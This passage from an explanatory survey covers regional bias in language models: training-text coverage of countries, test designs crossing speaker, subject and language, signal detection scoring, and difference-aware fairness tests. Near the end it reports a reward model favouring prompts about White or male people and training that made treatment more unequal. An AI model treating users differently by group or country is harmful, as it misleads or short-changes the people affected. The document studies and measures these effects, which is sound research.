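In *NaijaFacts*, by contrast, asking in Yorùbá gave no advantage on Nigerian facts. The kind of fact may again explain the difference. Several models could place the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia only when asked in Arabic, perhaps because most text about him is in Arabic. The Nigerian health survey's report is in English, so its figures may hardly appear in Yorùbá text.

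Guessing could also produce the advantage that Aggarwal and colleagues found. For example, a model that answers "Nepal" to every difficult question in Nepali will be right whenever Nepal is the answer, so its score would overstate its knowledge of Nepal. Naming the country doesn't help when the question asks for a number, such as a fertility rate.

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, asked questions that a model couldn't answer with this kind of guess, such as the years of wars and leaders' births and the regions where monuments and national parks are. The test covered nine countries in seven languages, and models often did better in English than in a country's main language. But the facts came from English Wikipedia, which may have favored English.

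### What is known about the training text

The models' errors suggest that their training text contains little about some countries, but direct evidence is limited. Much of that evidence comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. In 2026, 0.61% of its pages were on websites with African country domains such as .ng (Nigeria), compared with 8.89% for Asian domains and 29.70% for European ones. One 2025 crawl included about 1.6 million pages from .ng and 58.7 million from .uk, although Nigeria has more than three times as many people as the UK.

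Domains are a rough guide to where text comes from. About 45% of the pages in 2026 were on .com and .net, which anyone can use. North American country domains made up only 1.59%, but this doesn't mean that North Americans write less than Asians. Server locations are also imperfect evidence, because a Nigerian newspaper can use an American server. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), an estimated 51.3% of C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, was hosted in the United States and 3.4% in India.

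Counts by language are more precise. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that African languages made up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of over four billion non-English web documents, while Russian made up 13.3%. On Wikipedia, 53 African languages together had less than 5% of the articles.

A shortage of Yorùbá text could explain why models do worse in Yorùbá, but not why they do badly on questions about Nigeria asked in English. Even the language effect doesn't depend only on the amount of text. Of the four Nigerian languages in *NaijaFacts*, Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles, about 1,600, but accuracy fell least in Pidgin, probably because it is close to English.

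Plenty of text in a language also doesn't guarantee good coverage of every country where people speak it. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) examined 13,462 datasets from language research and could clearly link only 18.2% of them to particular countries. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4% of those links, while 39 of 197 countries had none. Datasets in Spanish often represent only some of the countries where people speak it. These are research datasets, not the web text that large models mainly learn from, so the figures are better evidence of which countries researchers can test than of which countries the models' training text covers.

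Models are also less accurate about some countries outside Africa. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) summarizes one benchmark in which models made more errors on economic data for poorer countries, and another in which they recalled events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil. The likely cause, according to the paper, is a shortage of training text. It cites an audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of the data on average.

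None of these comparisons proves that the shortage of text causes the errors, because poorly documented countries differ from well-documented ones in other ways. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes Nigeria's official tables, then ask both the *NaijaFacts* questions. Afolabi and colleagues propose adding such tables to training as a next step.

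## How to separate regional bias from real regional differences

When a Nigerian user gets a wrong answer, the cause may be the model's assumptions about the user, its limited knowledge of Nigeria, its weakness in the language used, or some mixture of these. Afolabi and colleagues varied the country a question was about and the language it was in, but did not state where the user was from. Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied the user's country, but asked only general questions in English. A test that combines the two designs can separate these causes, as long as the tester decides beforehand what a good answer would be for each region.

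### Four types of question

Before writing any prompts, the tester sorts the questions into four types, according to what a region cue should do to the answer.

| Type | Example | What a region cue should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | How many bones does an adult have? | Nothing |
| Answer fixed by local rules or facts | When does the fiscal year start? | Switch the answer to the one for that place |
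| Probability that varies by place | What is causing this fever? | Shift the probabilities by as much as local rates justify |
| Values | Should I take a job abroad or stay near my parents? | Add relevant facts, such as local law, without replacing what the person wants |

Rewording a question can change its type. The answer to "When does the fiscal year start?" depends on the user's country, but "When does Australia's fiscal year start?" has the same answer for everyone. Many everyday questions also mix types. Whether someone should see a doctor about a fever depends on the likely cause, the local health system, and how much risk they will accept. Scoring those parts separately is easier than scoring the whole reply.

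A model fails on questions with local answers when it gives everyone the same reply. *MAPLE* (2026) introduces LocalNewsQA, a test that pairs each question, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", with two places that have different correct answers, to see whether the model changes its reply. A test that covered only the United States would not detect this failure, because a model that always gave the American answer would do well on it.

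For probabilities, the size of the change matters as well as its direction. One way to score it is to convert each probability to odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't) and compare the model's change with the correct one on a logarithmic scale:

share of warranted change = ln(model's odds in A / model's odds in B) / ln(correct odds in A / correct odds in B)

A score of 1 means the model's estimate changed by the right amount between regions, 0 means it didn't change, and anything above 1 means it changed too much. If the correct probabilities of malaria in two towns are 66.7% and 0.4%, as in the Bayes' rule example, a model that gives 40% and 10% has made only 29% of the warranted change.

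Models can react far too weakly to information about how common something is. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the prompt gave the share of texts written by AI, and models judged whether each text was AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of AI authorship by 16. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, made only 6% to 51% of the warranted change.

Questions about values have no correct answer, but a tester can still check whether a reply gets the local law right and respects what the person said they wanted. The tester should keep those scores separate from accuracy scores, or a disagreement about family duty will look like a factual error.

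### Crossing speaker, subject and language

The simplest complete design uses two countries and two languages. The tester writes matched questions about Britain and Nigeria, such as each country's fertility rate, and asks each one as a British user and as a Nigerian user, in English and in Yorùbá. That makes eight prompts for each pair of questions. Every question names its country, so the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

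The table shows invented results for the four combinations in English.

| User | Questions about Britain | Questions about Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| British | 80% | 60% |
| Nigerian | 75% | 55% |

When each user asks about their own country, the model's accuracy is 80% for the British user and 55% for the Nigerian user, a gap of 25 points. Changing only the user from British to Nigerian lowers accuracy by 5 points, whichever country the question is about. This is the speaker effect. The other 20 points are a knowledge effect, since accuracy falls by that much when only the subject changes from Britain to Nigeria, whoever is asking. Those 20 points would remain even if the model treated both users alike.

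A regression estimates the same effects from all eight prompts at once:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × speaker + b₂ × subject + b₃ × language + b₄ × (speaker × subject)

Each variable is either 0 or 1. "Speaker" is 1 for a Nigerian user, "subject" is 1 for a question about Nigeria, and "language" is 1 for Yorùbá.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Accuracy for a British user who asks about Britain in English | 80 |
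| b₁ | Speaker effect on questions about Britain | −5 |
| b₂ | Knowledge effect for a British user | −20 |
| b₃ | Language effect of asking in Yorùbá | Needs the Yorùbá prompts |
| b₄ | Extra change when a Nigerian user asks about Nigeria | 0 |

The last term is an interaction, which means the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose the Nigerian user scored 50% on Nigeria instead of 55%. The gap would be 30 points, b₄ would be −5, and the way the gap divides would depend on which variable changes first. Changing the user first gives 5 + 25, while changing the subject first gives 20 + 10. The tester should report the extra 5 points as an interaction rather than assign them to either cause.

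The effect of naming a region sometimes depends on the model. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, telling a model it was from China brought its answers to a moral questionnaire closer to those of Chinese participants. This worked better on Chinese models than on American ones, a difference that an average over all the models would have hidden.

The equation above also assumes that Yorùbá lowers accuracy equally for both subjects. In the *NaijaFacts* results, the gap between countries was smaller in Yorùbá than in English, so a real analysis would need a subject-by-language term. It should also give each matched pair of questions its own baseline, because some topics are harder than others.

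Researchers usually analyze right-or-wrong answers with logistic regression, which works in log-odds and keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Using log-odds can create a small interaction that is absent in the percentages. For example, drops from 80% to 75% and from 60% to 55% are both 5 points, but in log-odds they are 0.29 and 0.20. A tester should therefore check the table of percentages before drawing conclusions from a small interaction coefficient (b₄).

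A regression cannot separate the effects of two things that always occur together in the data. If every country in one region is poor and every country in the other is rich, an effect of region looks the same as an effect of income. AlDahoul and colleagues could separate the two in their study of academic requests because their list of Global South countries included rich ones, such as Qatar and Singapore.

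### Controls

Besides the blind condition, the test needs an irrelevant label, such as a favorite color. If the country comes from a location field, the tester can enter "Unknown", though Col and Chan found that this word can affect replies by itself.

A peer review experiment shows why a comparison with the blind condition isn't enough. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used each model's ratings of anonymous papers to set a fixed threshold for acceptance, then added the authors' institution. QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of the papers it had previously rejected when the institution was highly ranked, and 17.5% when it was low-ranked. Many of the changes may therefore have come from chance or from naming any institution at all, rather than from prestige.

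AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used irrelevant details to set a minimum size for a believable effect. Models judged whether political claims from invented social media accounts were true or false. The profiles gave a job and an origin, such as "Indian-born", along with the irrelevant details, like a star sign and a favorite color. The main question was whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant made it doubt people with lower-status jobs.

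This training changed reactions to a favorite-color emoji as much as it changed reactions to a job. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore counted an effect of the job only if it clearly exceeded the changes for irrelevant details. Two models met this standard, both trained with versions of the same open recipe, and the effect was less than one percentage point. Training also changed the effect of the account's origin by less than one percentage point in every model family.

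The profiles also included a detail that should affect judgments, a record of two earlier posts rated false. A model that ignores this record may not be using the profile at all, in which case its giving the same judgments regardless of origin isn't evidence of fairness. The record barely changed the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it changed all three models' ratings when they scored claims from 0 to 100. In a regional test, questions with local answers can check whether a model uses the region cue. If it gives an Australian user the American fiscal year, it probably isn't using the cue, so equal accuracy on other questions is weak evidence of fairness.

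The test also needs several wordings for each region. Tonneau and colleagues compared how different cues about race changed a model's answers to each question. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical (correlation 0.98). The changes for a single group were less similar across different types of cue (0.66), so how the prompt signaled race mattered more than which race it signaled. Smaller rewordings may affect the results less. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports that 14 of 17 language features shifted in the same direction under all three persona wordings tested, though by different amounts.

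Repeated runs reduce the influence of chance. If the model chooses from a list, the tester should also reverse the order of the options. Yes-or-no questions need both a positive and a negative version because Huang and colleagues found a preference for "no". With 100 pairs of questions, eight prompts for each pair, five wordings and three runs, the design requires 12,000 replies per model.

Testing many countries produces false alarms. If a tester compares 20 countries with the blind condition and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is about 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. Howell and colleagues found in their peer review experiment that most effects on rejection didn't reliably remain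 significant after correction for multiple tests. When the model acted as an editor, it gave lower quality scores to authors at less prestigious universities, and this effect remained significant after correction in all three fields of research.

### A stricter threshold or weaker discrimination

Some judgments are verdicts, such as accepting or rejecting a claim. A model can treat speakers from one region worse in two ways: it may demand stronger evidence from them, or it may be less able to tell their true claims from their false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures these separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

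d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and F is the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling true claims from false ones. A positive c means a strict threshold for accepting claims, and a negative c means a lenient one.

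In this invented example, a model judges the same claims, half of them true, from speakers in three regions.

| Speaker's region | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 69% | 7% | 81% | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| C | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A test that used only true claims would show the same 15-point loss for B and C. Adding false claims shows that the model is stricter with speakers from B, but has trouble telling true claims from false ones when the speaker is from C. Lowering the threshold for accepting a claim would help honest speakers from B, but for C it would only make the model accept more false claims along with the true ones.

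Models with nearly the same accuracy can make opposite kinds of errors. Dong and colleagues describe two models that had to decide when to use a software tool. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

The threshold also seems easier to move than discrimination. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tests whether adding text to the prompt makes models more resistant to misinformation. In Llama 3.1 8B, several of these additions shifted c by about 0.3 but hardly changed discrimination. One was a message unrelated to the claims, which is another reason to include an irrelevant label as a control.

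A model's threshold for accepting a claim should change when the share of true claims differs between regions. In the experiment on AI-written texts, raising the stated share of AI texts made models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, with little change in how well they told AI texts from human ones. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. In a paired test, however, speakers from every region make the same claims, so the share of true claims is identical and a stricter threshold for one region is an effect of the speaker.

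The formulas can't be used directly when a model accepts every true claim, because z is then infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 50 out of 50 becomes 99.0%. The formulas also assume that the model's evidence is equally spread out for true and false claims. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that this assumption failed for all three models tested, so a change in threshold could look like a change in d′. Asking for ratings instead of verdicts lets a tester measure discrimination at many thresholds. The temperature should stay the same for every region, because Cacioli found that it affected both discrimination and the threshold.

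### When a speaker's origin is evidence

Giving less weight to someone's word because of where they are from may be an example of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility. But where someone is from can also be a good reason to believe them. A person who lives beside a river is more likely to know whether it flooded this morning than a person on another continent.

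Suppose there is a 10% chance that the river flooded. In this invented example, a resident would report a flood 90% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't. Someone far away who relies on rumors would report a flood 60% of the time if there was one and 30% of the time if there wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the resident's report raises the probability of a flood to 66.7%, and the distant person's raises it to 18.2%. A model that gave both reports equal weight would be ignoring relevant evidence.

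Now suppose both speakers attach the same video, which is 100 times as likely to exist if the flood was real. The probabilities become 99.5% and 95.7%. The gap shrinks from 48.5 points to less than 4 because most of the evidence now comes from the video rather than the speaker.

When the whole argument is in the text, the speaker's origin may add no useful information. A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the one before, wherever its author lives. The same goes for the statement on Taiwan that DeepSeek rated, since the model could read the whole argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than language models' judgments.

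Even for local facts, a speaker's origin is only a rough guide to what they could have seen. Someone born beside the river may have moved away years ago, and a hotel owner who still lives there may have a reason to deny the flood. Asking whether the speaker was there that morning is more useful than asking where they are from.

A tester can check whether a model uses a speaker's location properly by varying that location, the subject of the claim and whether the prompt includes evidence the model can check. The model should trust residents more than outsiders about local events, but this advantage should shrink when the prompt includes a video of the event and disappear when the claim is about chemistry. In a regression, the advantage would appear as an interaction between the speaker's location and the subject. That interaction is warranted here because the speaker is reporting something,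 but it would not be if the speaker were only asking a question whose answer the model already knows.

### Scoring the differences a model should recognize

Tests that only check for unequal treatment reward a model for ignoring every difference. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models had this problem. They built eight new tests, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and the same in the other half.

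Four of the tests are descriptive, meaning that the answers depend on facts. In one, the model must choose which of two countries, such as Togo and Sierra Leone, has a higher percentage of Christians. Another, which covers 105 countries, is about which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum in the United States because of persecution in a given country. The other four tests are normative, meaning that the answers depend on values. One is about which of two people should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues state the values behind these tests so that others can reject them.

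They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct differences / all questions with a real difference

contextual awareness = correct differences / (correct differences + invented differences)

A model that correctly identifies 800 of 1,000 real differences and invents 100 where there are none has a difference awareness of 0.80 and a contextual awareness of 800/900, or 0.89. A model that always picks "the groups are the same" scores zero on difference awareness. One that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a real difference, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

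Of the ten models tested, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular fairness tests, at 0.95 or above, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were better at not inventing differences but no better at recognizing real ones. All ten models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the flaw in the older tests doesn't depend on the model.

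Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognizing real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was when given this instruction. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to report more differences that didn't exist. A single general instruction therefore seems unlikely to enable a model to distinguish real differences from false ones.

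None of the eight tests varies where the user lives, but their scores would also work for a test that did. It would need some questions whose correct answers depend on the user's region and some whose answers are the same everywhere. A model that gave every user the American emergency number would fail, even though it treated everyone the same.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant details

Developers can also try to train speaker effects away. Demir, Shen and colleagues did this for race and gender in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), but they did not study region. Counterfactual invariance means that a reply stays essentially the same when an irrelevant detail about the person changes.

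Researchers made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or White, or female or male. A language model sorted the pairs according to a written policy. It classified 1,737 pairs as needing equivalent replies and 379 pairs, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, as needing different ones. It classified the other 466 as acceptable either way.

Ordinary training taught a small Qwen model to produce replies that got high scores from a reward model, a program that scores replies as human raters might. The replies became more helpful, but the treatment of different groups became more unequal. The reward model was part of the cause. In 69.0% of comparisons, it scored identical replies higher when the prompt described a White person, and in 73.8%, when the prompt described a man. It also tended to give higher scores to replies written for the group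 that the prompt named.

The most successful remedy compares the replies for both groups under the same prompt. For a man and a woman, a program takes the replies written for the man, changes words such as "he" to "she", and has the reward model score them alongside the replies written for the woman. It then does the reverse and adjusts the rewards to bring the average scores together. Three language models rated this version highest for equal treatment. The remedy slowed the growth of the gap in yes-or-no decisions about people but didn't prevent it.

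Demir and colleagues also tested whether the correction suppressed differences that should remain. They trained the model on all kinds of prompts but applied the correction only to pairs that called for equivalent replies. On some of Wang and colleagues' questions that involve a real difference, the corrected model gave fewer right answers than a model with ordinary training. On prompts that called for a difference in longer replies, the corrected model did better than the ordinarily trained one and about as well as before training. The correction may therefore have suppressed some warranted differences, though not consistently.

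This risk would probably be greater for region, because the correct answer depends on country more often than on race or gender. If the sorting model wrongly classified a question about a fever as one that should get the same reply everywhere, training would make the trained model less likely to mention malaria where it is common. Swapping words would also fail for many replies. For example, "In India, the fiscal year starts on April 1" becomes false if a program replaces "India" with "Australia".

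A regional version would need to leave out questions whose answers depend on the place, or train on them with the correct answer for each place. The developer could then compare the model before and after training on all four types of question. If the gap on the number of bones shrinks but the model starts giving Australians the American fiscal year, the training has removed a correct difference.
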